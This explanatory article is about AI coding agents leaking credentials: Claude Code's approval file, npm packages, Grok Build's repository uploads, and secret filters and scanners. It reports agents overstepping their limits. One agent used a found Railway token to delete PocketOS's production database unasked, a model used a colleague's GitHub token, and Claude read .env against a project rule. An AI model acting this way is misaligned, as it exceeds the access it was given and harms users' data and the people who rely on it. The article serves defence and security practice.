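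Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project's folder, so that the command can run without a question next time. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the rule covers whatever the prompt offered. Sometimes this is a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm test`, and sometimes it is one exact command, which Claude Code saves word for word. The shop's file might now look like this:

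```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=maple-7731 psql -h db.shop.internal -U orders_app -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders' orders)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The second rule is of little use to the developer because it matches only that one query. A slightly different query will probably need a new approval, which may save the password again.

The agent had already exposed the password by reading `.env`. Saving the rule copies the password in plain text to a second file, where malicious software on the developer's computer could also find it. The password becomes public if somebody commits that file and pushes it to a public repository.

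Claude Code does try to prevent this. The first time it writes the file inside a git repository, it adds the file to the user's global ignore list, which tells git to leave it out of every project on that computer. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) describes three situations in which the list doesn't help:

- The developer turns the folder into a git repository only later.
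- Somebody copies the project to another computer, where the global list has no such entry.
- The file is already in the repository. Git doesn't apply ignore rules to files it is tracking, so each new approval can go out with the next commit.

A project can have an ignore list of its own, `.gitignore`, which travels with the code. Claude Code doesn't add the file there.

The agent itself may also commit the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed the file. The co-author line doesn't show whether the user or the agent chose which files to commit. A user who tells the agent to commit everything makes much the same mistake as one who types the git command, but may not know that the settings file exists. Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about `.env` and `credentials.json`, but according to KIberblick they don't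 mention the agent's own settings file.

### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro researchers Shmulik Cohen and Matan Giladi searched public GitHub between November 1 and 3, 2026, and found 104,185 copies of the approval file in 103,617 repositories. They counted a value as a secret if it either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer agreed.

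| Where the secrets were | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379, in 1,122 copies |
| Older versions of that file, and in no current copy | 734, in 509 repositories |
| Shared settings files and saved agent conversations | 426 |
| Total | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

The 426 is the total minus the first two rows. Some coverage mistakes the number of files for the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the approval files, and TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) makes the same mistake with a rounded figure.

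Apiiro's rule for passwords makes the count conservative in one respect. It would have excluded the shop's password because `db.shop.internal` is not a public address. This exclusion is sensible for measuring what a stranger could use, but an intruder inside the shop's network could still log in with the password.

The fullest breakdown of the 1,379 secrets is in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Keys in a provider's format make up 636 of them, and passwords or tokens for public servers the other 743. It lists these types, which cover about half of the total:

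| Secret | Number | What it could open |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | 379 | A database, with that account's permissions |
| Supabase service-role key | 122 | Every table in a project, despite row-level security |
| Supabase account token | 103 | The management of the account's projects |
| SSH login for a public server | 43 | A command line on that server |
| GitHub, GitLab or npm token | 42 | Code repositories or published packages |
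| AWS key | 23 | Amazon cloud services |
| Private key | 6 | Any system that trusts the key |

The 501 secrets in the first two rows, more than a third of the total, open a database with no further steps. Apiiro's examples include a production token for the payment company Square, a database vendor's own administrator key and the owner password for a medical records database.

Apiiro didn't try any of the secrets or connect to any of the servers, so nobody knows how many of the secrets worked. One organization confirmed, after the researchers warned it, that its key had been live. The file had been public for at least 217 days in half of the repositories, and for more than a year in 118 of them. A secret may have been public for less time than its file, because the file grows with each approval.

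The rate averaged 1.1% but varied greatly with file size. Apiiro found a secret in about one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Some small files may contain no approved commands, since Claude Code also uses the file for a few unrelated preferences, such as whether to show tips, according to Anthropic's documentation. One in ten is the more relevant figure for a developer who has worked on one project for months and approved commands freely.

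Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote complete approved commands to a project file by default. The researchers reproduced the behavior with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attribute it to the application rather than the model. A more careful model could still help by not writing passwords into commands.

### Anthropic's reply

Users had reported the problem long before Apiiro did. A bug report from August 2025 described it, and later ones added that the file was sometimes missing from the ignore list. According to TechSpot, all of these reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity, and no fix followed. In February 2026, ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* had also warned that developers were pushing coding agents' settings folders containing secrets to public repositories.

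Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on November 7 on Hacker News, a discussion site unrelated to The Hacker News, that the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". Until then, Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands. Cherny mentioned a basic secret scan as one possible addition, but the team wanted to build prototypes first, and he gave no date.

Cherny also argued that the public copies came from people who had created the files and checked them in by hand. That may be true of many of them, but it fits poorly with the 539 repositories in which Claude had co-authored a change to the file. He advised using auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine permission questions so that users don't have to maintain lists of rules. Another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save sensitive commands to the settings files, and Cherny called this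 a "good catch".

On November 30, Blanco still described the old behavior as current. A secret scan would catch keys in a recognizable format but miss many ordinary passwords, which look like any other word in a command. Two popular scanners both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. Keeping the approvals outside the project folder would probably prevent more leaks, because it works for every kind of secret.

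Developers can avoid most of the danger by having the agent put the variable's name in the command. If the shop's agent runs `psql "$DATABASE_URL"`, the shell fills in the connection string and the saved rule contains only the name. KIberblick also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps the password out of the file, but a pattern as broad as `psql *` would let the agent run any query without asking, including one that deletes orders.

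An example setting in Anthropic's documentation forbids Claude Code from reading `.env`. This is a rule for the application to enforce, unlike the note in AGENTS.md that Claude ignored in the Cursor case. It doesn't stop the agent from running `env`, which prints the same secrets if they are in the shell's environment.

### Packages, instruction files and transcripts

The approval file can become public through npm, the registry where JavaScript developers share code as packages, as well as through GitHub. A package can include everything in the project's folder. Williams (2026) explains in *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* that this includes the approval file unless the developer excludes it in the package's own settings. An entry in git's global ignore list does not keep the file out of the package.

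The security company Lakera measured how often this happens, prompted by a developer who had noticed the files in published packages. Lakera followed npm's feed of changes through roughly 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Credentials turned up in 33 of the files, across 30 packages. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, in bdtechtalks, reports these counts, which are from April 2026. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* traces the leak to the same "allow always" choice.

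Lakera's rate of one file in 13 is about seven times Apiiro's rate on GitHub, but the two aren't directly comparable. Lakera may have counted secrets that Apiiro's rules exclude, and a feed of changes overrepresents packages with active developers, who may also approve more commands. Thirty is a tiny share of all the packages, but one popular package can put the same password on thousands of computers.

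Developers share some files deliberately, and any secrets in them spread too. Teams commit `.claude/settings.json`, the shared version of the settings, and Apiiro found secrets in 298 of 76,011 public copies. Teams also commit instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of every session. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, reports live keys in these files too. Its researchers repeatedly saw a note on fixing an "API key invalid" error that marked the placeholder key as the problem, so the natural next step is to write in a real key.

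A key in an instruction file leaks to people who read the repository. The application also loads it into the context in every session, for every developer on the project, whether or not the task needs it. Any prompt injection in a later session could then expose the key without the agent having to search for it.

Saved conversations are the most direct route from tool output to the public. Some developers keep transcripts of their agents' sessions in the project folder to record why the code looks as it does, and these may contain everything the tools returned. If the shop's developer kept one, the error message that quoted the connection string could go to GitHub with the next commit, even though nobody had approved a command containing the password. KIberblick therefore advises teams to assume that agents' folders and memory files may contain secrets, and to treat them like `.env`.

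### Whole repositories uploaded by Grok Build

A developer who commits none of these files can still expose a secret if the coding agent uploads the project. Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes a 2026 case involving Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. A security researcher captured its network traffic and found that it was sending developers' entire git repositories to a cloud storage bucket without making this obvious to them.

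The researcher had put a fake API key and a fake database password in a `.env` file to see where they would go. Both appeared unredacted in the traffic. A real developer's secrets would presumably have appeared there too.

A hosted agent has to send some text to the provider, as with the shop's error message, but uploading the repository doesn't depend on what the model needs to read. A filter on tool output would not affect the upload. A full git repository also contains its history, so the upload could include a password that the developer deleted last year. Captured traffic can show what left the computer, but not how long the company kept it or which employees could open it.

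### Revoking before deleting

Apiiro advises anyone who finds a password in a public file to replace the password first and clean up afterwards. People tend to delete the file first, but that removes only one copy, and the password still works for anyone who has another.

Git keeps many of these copies, because removing a file from the latest version leaves it in the history. Apiiro found 734 secrets that remained only in older versions, most of them because somebody had deleted the file. Owners can rewrite the history to remove a file from every version, but this doesn't change copies that other people control. Apiiro found 211 forks, made from 74 repositories, that contained the same secrets as the originals. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that a credential may survive somewhere even after its owner purges the commits and uploads the clean history.

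Some copies end up where owners are unlikely to look. Truffle Security, which makes one of the two scanners, searched The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories collected up to August 2025 for training language models. Deleting a file from GitHub after that date would not have removed it from the snapshot. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 of the credentials still worked when the company tried them in July 2026. Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

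These figures show that secrets can stay usable for years after publication, so a developer who finds an old one in an approval file shouldn't assume it has expired. The figures don't measure what share of all leaked secrets still work, and most of them have nothing to do with agents.

The old key can still be used after a new one is created, unless someone deactivates it. For the shop, the administrator would change the password of `orders_app`, give the new one to the programs that need it and close any connections still open under the old one. The change may interrupt the shop for a few minutes, which is probably why people put it off. The administrator should then check the database's logs for logins from unfamiliar addresses, since changing the password doesn't undo anything a thief has already done.

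After that, the developer can clean up the repository with three commands, which KIberblick recommends:

```bash
git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json
git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json
echo ".claude/settings.local.json" >> .gitignore
```

The first lists every commit that changed the file, even if somebody has since deleted it. The second makes git stop tracking the file but leaves it on the computer, and the third adds it to the project's own ignore list. The developer still has to commit these changes and delete the password from the local file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so an old version may remain on the computer for a while.

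Warning an owner can also alert strangers to the exposed password. Apiiro notified the owners it had found on November 2 and 3, and where it had no private contact, it posted a public issue asking them to replace the secret. Anyone watching the repository could also read the issue. If the owner only deleted the file, the password would still work after strangers had learned where to find it.

If the developer tests the new password by asking Claude Code to log in to the database, the agent may propose another command with the password written out. Choosing "don't ask again" could then save the new password in the same file.

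## An agent that used a token it found

The secrets in Claude Code's approval files were dangerous because strangers could find them. An agent on the developer's computer can also find secrets and do damage with them, even if nobody has stolen them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments.

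### One request to Railway

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, a Friday. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder posted the fullest account on X the next day, and in Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the sequence is as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
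2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the token.

The volume held the production data. Deleting it took nine seconds and also deleted the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

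In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. When Crane asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is less certain, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

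Railway recovered the data by April 27. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* mentions only a more recent backup, which might lack the last few changes. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

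The harm came from the agent using a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and no attacker was involved. Neither Crane nor Railway reports that an outsider received the token, although the model's provider presumably did if the agent read it into its context. Blocking suspicious websites or checking the agent's messages for secrets would not have helped, because the agent sent the token only to Railway, which had issued it.

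### Other models that went looking

Developers describe similar behavior in system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested their models. In the card for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, Anthropic reports about as little misaligned behavior overall as in the previous version, but more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings".

In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video about the card, Papirus describes a case from Anthropic's internal testing. A user asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking for credentials, it searched the system, found an access token belonging to one of the user's colleagues and used it. This closely resembles the first part of the PocketOS case, except that the user had asked for the result. But the colleague had not agreed to lend the token, and GitHub would presumably have recorded the request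 under the colleague's name.

One case shows that a model can use a token it found, but not how often this happens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the model took or attempted actions users had not asked for, at low absolute rates, but that category is much wider than using found credentials. In realistic browsing and office tests, OpenAI found the later GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that involve excessive access or getting around controls.

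Newer models may therefore be safer, but even a low rate matters to a company that runs many agents. If an agent misused a found token once in 100,000 tasks (an invented figure), a company running 1,000 tasks a day could expect a misuse about every 100 days, and the damage would depend on what the token gave access to.

### Limits on a token

An account's permissions limit what someone can do with a stolen database password. For an API token, the service that issues it sets the limits, often as scopes, which are named permissions such as `domains:write` for changing domain settings. Some services also restrict a token to particular resources, such as one domain or project.

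Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Railway has tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. Railway also lets outside applications ask a user for specific permissions through OAuth. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

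Both have a point. The account, workspace and project levels limit where a token works, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they don't limit what it can do there. If the token had worked only in staging, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the production volume, but Crane couldn't have used it to manage production domains. A token for the production project would have let Crane manage the domains, but presumably would also have let the agent delete the volume. The personal blog Rentier Digital points out that GitHub, Cloudflare and Stripe already offered finer limits, and that Stripe has had restricted keys since 2018.

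Separate tokens for reading and deleting are useful because most tasks don't require deleting anything. An agent investigating a fault could have a token that allows it to list volumes and read their status, while an administrator keeps the token that allows deletion. The separation achieves nothing if both tokens are in the same folder, since an agent that finds one can find the other.

A token should also expire. Abdelwahab calls the PocketOS token long-lived, and it was still valid when the agent came across it during unrelated work. If it had expired when Crane finished with the domains, the agent could not have used it.

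Each agent should have its own identity at the service too. Railway's API treated the agent's request just like one from a person or an automatic deployment script. If agents have separate identities, the service can apply stricter rules to them, and its log shows which agent made a change. But a service treats whoever presents a bearer token as the token's owner, so a separate identity would not have helped PocketOS while its agent could still use Crane's token.

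### A domain setting for an hour

Suppose the shop's developer wants an agent to point `orders.shop.example` at a new version of the order page. The hosting company in this example offers finer limits than Railway did. At 10:00, the developer creates a token for the job. The agent receives only a long random string, and the host keeps a record of what that string allows:

```json
{
  "holder": "domain-agent",
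  "action": "domain:update",
  "resource": "production/orders.shop.example",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T11:00:00Z"
}
```

For each request, the host checks the time, the action and the resource, and refuses the request if any of them doesn't match. The table compares this token with an unrestricted one that never expires.

| Request | Unrestricted, permanent token | One domain setting, one hour |
|---|---|---|
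| 10:20: point the domain at the new page | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10:20: point the domain at a thief's server | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10:20: change another domain | Accepted | Refused |
| 10:20: read the database password in the project's settings | Accepted | Refused |
| 10:20: delete the production volume | Accepted | Refused |
| 11:05: change the domain again | Accepted | Refused |
| Next year: delete the production volume | Accepted | Refused |

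A token like this would have prevented the PocketOS deletion even if the agent had found it within the hour. But a thief could still use it to send the shop's customers to a fake order page and collect their passwords. The domain would still point there after the token expired at 11:00.

The unrestricted token also gains access as the host adds features. If the host adds a way to export customer data, the token will allow that too, without anyone at the shop having to approve it.

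As with short-lived database passwords, a trusted program could create a token for each job. But that program would need a powerful credential of its own, and the developer would have to store it where the agent couldn't read it.

### Confirmation and delayed deletion

A service can also protect data from a token that is too powerful. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a person who had clicked the wrong button, but an agent could easily type it too. In a Hacker News discussion copied on Brian Lovin's website, one commenter argues that agents will "happily automate away" such prompts, and that the solution therefore has to be permissions.

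Approval through a separate channel is stronger if the agent can't use that channel. An agent that reads the developer's email could approve its own request there. Requiring approval also holds up legitimate scripts that delete temporary databases at night, when nobody is awake to approve them.

Railway chose to delay deletion instead. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted volumes at once. After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours and delayed the deletion of backups too. The service doesn't have to distinguish mistakes from legitimate requests for this to work, and ordinary scripts can run as before.

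However, the 48-hour delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but a company that closed for the weekend soon after a Friday afternoon deletion wouldn't find out until Monday, after the 48 hours had run out. The delay also doesn't protect secrets, because an agent that uses a found token to read customer records exposes them immediately, and that can't be undone.

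### What MCP requires

Railway also runs an MCP server, which it had promoted the day before the incident. Crane objects that this server relies on the same broad permissions. But according to Abdelwahab, users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the client can reach, and the client receives short-lived tokens that it doesn't need to store on disk. He also says the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to call.

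MCP's authorization rules cover servers that a client reaches over the web. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client builds up its permissions in steps. If the shop's host ran such a server, the process could look like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and names the scope it needs, such as `domains:read`.
2. The user logs in and approves, and the client receives a token with that scope.
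3. The agent tries to change a domain. The server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `domains:write`.
4. The client requests a new token that covers both scopes, then tries again.

The agent starts with little access, and the user can refuse when it needs more. But if the server doesn't name a scope in the first step, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is supposed to be minimal, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. A client that connects to a server that does this could get delete permission before it has done anything.

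Permissions also accumulate. The protocol recommends that each new request include the scopes the client requested earlier, so that the client keeps access it still needs. An agent that needed to delete one volume in the morning may still be able to delete others in the afternoon.

The rules on where a client may use a token are stricter than the rules on how much the token can do. The table draws on the main specification and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

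| Rule | Who must follow it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Request only the scopes the task needs | Client | Recommended |
| Name the missing scopes when refusing a request | Server | Recommended |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Login service | Recommended |
| State which server a new token is for | Client | Required |
| Reject tokens issued for another service | Server | Required |
| Pass the client's token on to another service | Server | Forbidden |

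The last rule bans what the protocol calls token passthrough. Suppose the shop's agent connects to an MCP server that manages domains through the hosting company's API. The server must not forward the agent's token to the hosting company. It needs a separate token from the hosting company's login service. Someone who steals the agent's token can then use it only at the MCP server, and can't bypass that server's limits by calling the hosting company directly.

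According to the Model Context Protocol, passthrough would also confuse the logs, because the hosting company could record a request under the wrong identity. But the ban on passthrough doesn't limit what the server's own token can do. If that token can delete volumes and the server offers a tool for deleting them, an agent can still cause the damage through the server.

These rules would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, because it sent the deletion request to Railway's API with `curl`, an ordinary command-line program, rather than through MCP. Authorization is also optional in MCP.

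### Four explanations for the loss

People have blamed the model, the token's broad permissions, Railway's handling of deletions and PocketOS's storage of the token. The evidence is strongest for the broad permissions and the immediate deletion, because Railway acknowledged both, and fixing either would have prevented most of the harm even with the same model. Crane was wrong when he first said the data was gone, but for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether it could be recovered, and his customers had to work without their records in the meantime.

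The case against the model is also fairly strong. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and a careful employee who hit a credential mismatch in staging would have asked for help before using an unrelated token. Anthropic had also recorded that the same model took too much initiative. The agent's confession is weaker evidence than Crane suggests, because the rule it quotes prohibits destructive git commands. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke only the spirit of that rule.

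Cursor, which advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, may deserve some of this blame. Crane cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic on the PocketOS case, so there is no public explanation of why the guardrails didn't stop the request.

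PocketOS made mistakes too. Crane told a critic that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", and the replies to sungkhum's Railway help forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, also fault the stored key. A recent backup with another company would have spared PocketOS most of the weekend's work. But Crane believed the token was only for domains, and Railway had not warned him that it could delete a database. Removing the file that held the token would have prevented this deletion. However, developers' computers usually hold other credentials, including logins saved by command-line programs, and an agent that can read the developer's files can often find those too.

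## Filtering secrets out of tool output

An agent can usually reach more credentials than anyone can find and remove, so some software checks what a tool returns and removes or blocks secrets before the model reads them. This output filtering takes little effort and prevents many accidental leaks. But a filter can only remove secrets it recognizes, and it can miss ordinary passwords because they look much like other words.

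### Where the checks are

The shop's connection string traveled from a configuration file into a program's environment, then into an error message and the model's context. Software can check for secrets at several points along such a route:

| Where the check is | System | What it checks | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a program inherits its variables | Codex, Gemini CLI | Names of variables, and sometimes values | Secrets in files, or issued while the program runs |
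| Before the agent opens a file | Codex, Claude Code | The file's path | The same secret somewhere else |
| Between the tool and the model | Docker's MCP gateway | Text going to and from MCP tools | Commands the agent runs in its own shell |
| Before text leaves the agent | GitHub Actions | The job's log | Comments and code changes |

### Variables and the programs that inherit them

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting, `shell_environment_policy`, that controls which environment variables Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passes to the shell commands it runs. An operator can pass on everything, a trimmed set or nothing, and then adjust the result by name. The shop's developer might use this:

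```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = false

[shell_environment_policy.filters]
"DATABASE_URL" = "exclude"
"*PASSWORD*" = "exclude"
```

The third line turns on a built-in filter that removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The developer has to add the last two lines because neither `DATABASE_URL` nor `PGPASSWORD` contains any of those words. A list of permitted variables, which Codex also supports, is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes secrets that nobody thought to forbid.

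The built-in filter used to be on by default. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still described it that way in May 2026, but by September the Chinese edition, *示例配置*, gave the opposite default. An operator who changes nothing now passes every environment variable to every command.

OpenAI's sample files don't explain the change, but the old default caused problems. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes tools that failed because they needed `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` and Codex had removed it. The user saw only "authentication failed". An unexplained failure like this could also mislead an agent, since the agent at PocketOS went looking for another token because of a credential problem. A filter should therefore notify the model when it removes something.

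Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a filter that checks the values of environment variables as well as their names. It removes variables that contain private keys, recognizable API keys or URLs with a username and password, so it should catch the shop's connection string under any name. It also always removes certain names, including `DATABASE_URL`. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the filter is on by default. The explanation describes the redaction as automatic, but the list of settings gives its default as `false`. An operator can check whether the filter is on by creating a variable called `TEST_SECRET` with a harmless value and asking the agent to print it.

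Removing a variable also takes it away from programs that need it. If the shop's agent runs tests that query the database, they will fail without `DATABASE_URL`.

### Files an agent may open

Asking the model not to read a file is the weakest way to protect it. In the April 2026 Cursor case, Claude read `.env` despite a rule against it in AGENTS.md, and the file's contents went to Anthropic's servers. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) calls prompts "guidance" and recommends sandboxes and hooks instead. His employer, GitGuardian, sells secret detection, but the Cursor case supports him.

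A rule that the application enforces doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex include a rule that denies access to any file matching `**/*.env`. This pattern misses `.env.local`, a common variant that often holds the same kind of secrets. For Claude Code, Goldberg's *From .env to Leakage* suggests the rule `Read(./.env*)`, which covers both names, but adds that it is "not guaranteed" to work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also has managed settings, which an organization deploys itself. A company could put the rule there to apply it on every computer without relying on each developer to remember it.

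Such rules protect a file but not the secret inside it. If the agent runs a script that loads `.env` and prints the connection string, the password reaches the model without the agent opening the file. Goldberg, whose company sells a product for monitoring coding agents, also reports that a colleague couldn't log in to Claude Code because it had loaded a proxy setting from a project's `.env` file by itself. Rules about what the model may read don't affect what the application loads for its own use. The post is undated, so Claude Code may have changed since.

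The blogger who reported the Cursor case planned to use a password manager that supplies `.env` as a virtual file and asks for approval whenever a program tries to open it. This works whichever command the agent uses to read the file. The blogger worried about approving a request that seemed to come from the application but came from the agent.

Some agents also have hooks, which run the operator's own program at a fixed point in the agent's loop. Codex can pass each shell command to a checking script before running it. Gemini CLI has hooks before and after each tool call and before each request to the model. A hook that runs after the tool can examine its output, so the operator doesn't have to predict which file or command a secret will come from.

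### Docker's gateway

Docker makes a gateway that passes messages between an application and its MCP servers. Its `--block-secrets` option scans what goes to the tools and what comes back for what Docker calls "content that looks like secrets of some kind". Docker's list of options shows it on by default. If the gateway finds a secret, it returns an error in place of the result. If the shop ran `query_orders` behind this gateway, and the connection string matched the gateway's rules, the model would receive only the error.

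The gateway has also blocked harmless calls. In *fix*, a change proposed to Docker's code in January, Pnkcaht (2026) reports that the filter mistook ordinary text for secrets, so tools such as `get_issue`, which only fetches the text of a bug report, kept failing. The only reliable workaround was to turn secret blocking off.

Pnkcaht's solution was to scan a tool's response only if the request had contained a secret. This would stop the false alarms, but as described it would also end the scanning of responses altogether, because the gateway already rejects any request that contains a secret. When the shop's agent asked for yesterday's orders, a request with no secret in it, the gateway would let the password through in the reply.

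### Masked logs on GitHub

GitHub Actions redacts secrets in a job's log, which anyone may be able to read if the project is public. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, the redaction covers every stored secret that the current job uses, along with some other text that GitHub recognizes as sensitive. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists the types that GitHub detects automatically, including database connection strings, bearer tokens in web requests and GitHub's own access tokens.

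This masking applies only to the log. In Aikido's test of the Gemini CLI workflow, the agent put its keys in an issue's description, where log masking has no effect. To stop such leaks, a system has to check each place the agent can write to. Copilot's scan of proposed code changes was one such check. Checking commits also helps with accidents, such as when Claude Code put the Gemini API key of Goldberg's chief executive in a test file and uploaded it to a branch of a project.

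### Recognizing a secret

Many services start the keys they issue with fixed text so that scanners can find them. GitHub's access tokens begin with `ghp_`, `gho_` or a similar prefix. A scanner looks for the prefix followed by the right number of permitted characters. Few harmless strings have this form, so false alarms are rare, but the method can't find passwords or keys that have no prefix.

Even prefix rules have gaps. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as settings files and web addresses. In one scanner, the surroundings made almost no difference, but for the five rules whose formats allow a key to end in a hyphen, the correct rule recognized only 52% of the keys that did. The rules required a "word boundary" after the key, meaning a point where a letter,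 digit or underscore meets some other kind of character, so they missed keys whose final hyphen was followed by a quotation mark.

For a key to the email service SendGrid, the last character is equally likely to be any of 64, and the rule misses every key that ends in a hyphen:

P(missed) = P(ends in a hyphen) × P(missed if it does) = 1/64 × 1 ≈ 1.6%

About one SendGrid customer in 64 therefore has a key that this scanner can never find. Gitleaks, a popular scanner, could detect nine types of key, but for six of them it missed the key if the next character was not on a fixed list. TruffleHog, also popular, had neither fault but recognized the fewest types. Mishra, who wrote the scanner with the hyphen fault, found no statistically significant difference in how many secrets the three detected. The tests used source code, and faults like these may matter more in tool output, which is less regular.

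Connection strings have no single issuer, but they do have a recognizable structure. This pattern finds the shop's:

`[a-z][a-z0-9+.-]*://[^:/@\s]+:([^@\s]+)@`

A pattern for connection URLs matches a scheme and `://`, then a username, a colon, and a password that runs up to the next `@`. A filter can replace only the password, so that the model still sees which server the connection failed to reach. But if the password is `maple@7731` and the `@` isn't encoded, the match ends too early, and the filter removes `maple` but leaves `7731` in the text. The pattern also misses PostgreSQL's other format, `host=db.shop.internal password=maple-7731`, which needs its own rule.

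### Shannon entropy

A random key with no prefix can still stand out because its characters are so varied. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures this variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i, and the sum includes each distinct character once. The result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one letter scores 0.

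The shop's password, `maple-7731`, has ten characters. The 7 appears twice, and eight others appear once each:

H = 8 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 2.66 + 0.46 = 3.12

Now take an invented 32-character key, `q7Rz2mTL4kWX9z7vcRp8smYTbN4dkHW6`. Sixteen characters appear once and eight appear twice:

H = 16 × (1/32) × log₂ 32 + 8 × (2/32) × log₂ 16 = 2.5 + 2 = 4.5

A scanner that flags any string above 4 bits of entropy per character finds the key but misses the password. Lowering the limit to 3 would catch the password, but it would also flag `customer_id`, an ordinary database column name. Its eleven characters are all different, so it scores log₂ 11, or about 3.46, which is higher than the password's score.

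The entropy of a string of n characters can't exceed log₂ n bits per character, so a ten-character password can't exceed 3.32 even if it is random. Scanners therefore usually test only long strings. Mishra's scanner tests quoted strings of at least 20 characters. Hexadecimal keys can't exceed 4 bits per character because they use only 16 different characters. A scanner needs a lower threshold to catch them, but that threshold also flags git commit hashes.

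### Secrets the system already knows

In exact matching, the operator gives the filter a list of the actual secrets, and the filter removes them wherever they appear. This is the main method in GitHub Actions and the only one here that reliably catches a weak password such as `maple-7731`.

The list has to contain every form in which the secret might appear. If the shop stores only the whole connection string and a program prints the password by itself, the filter won't find a match. SonarSource's *RSPEC 7633* describes the same problem on GitHub, where the log filter doesn't match the individual values after a job takes apart a secret that contains several. GitHub therefore advises against storing structured data as a secret. While it runs, a job can also register more values with the `add-mask` command, which GitHub's *About secrets* recommends for any sensitive value that isn't stored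 as a secret. The shop could use it for the password alone, and for the percent-encoded form if there is one.

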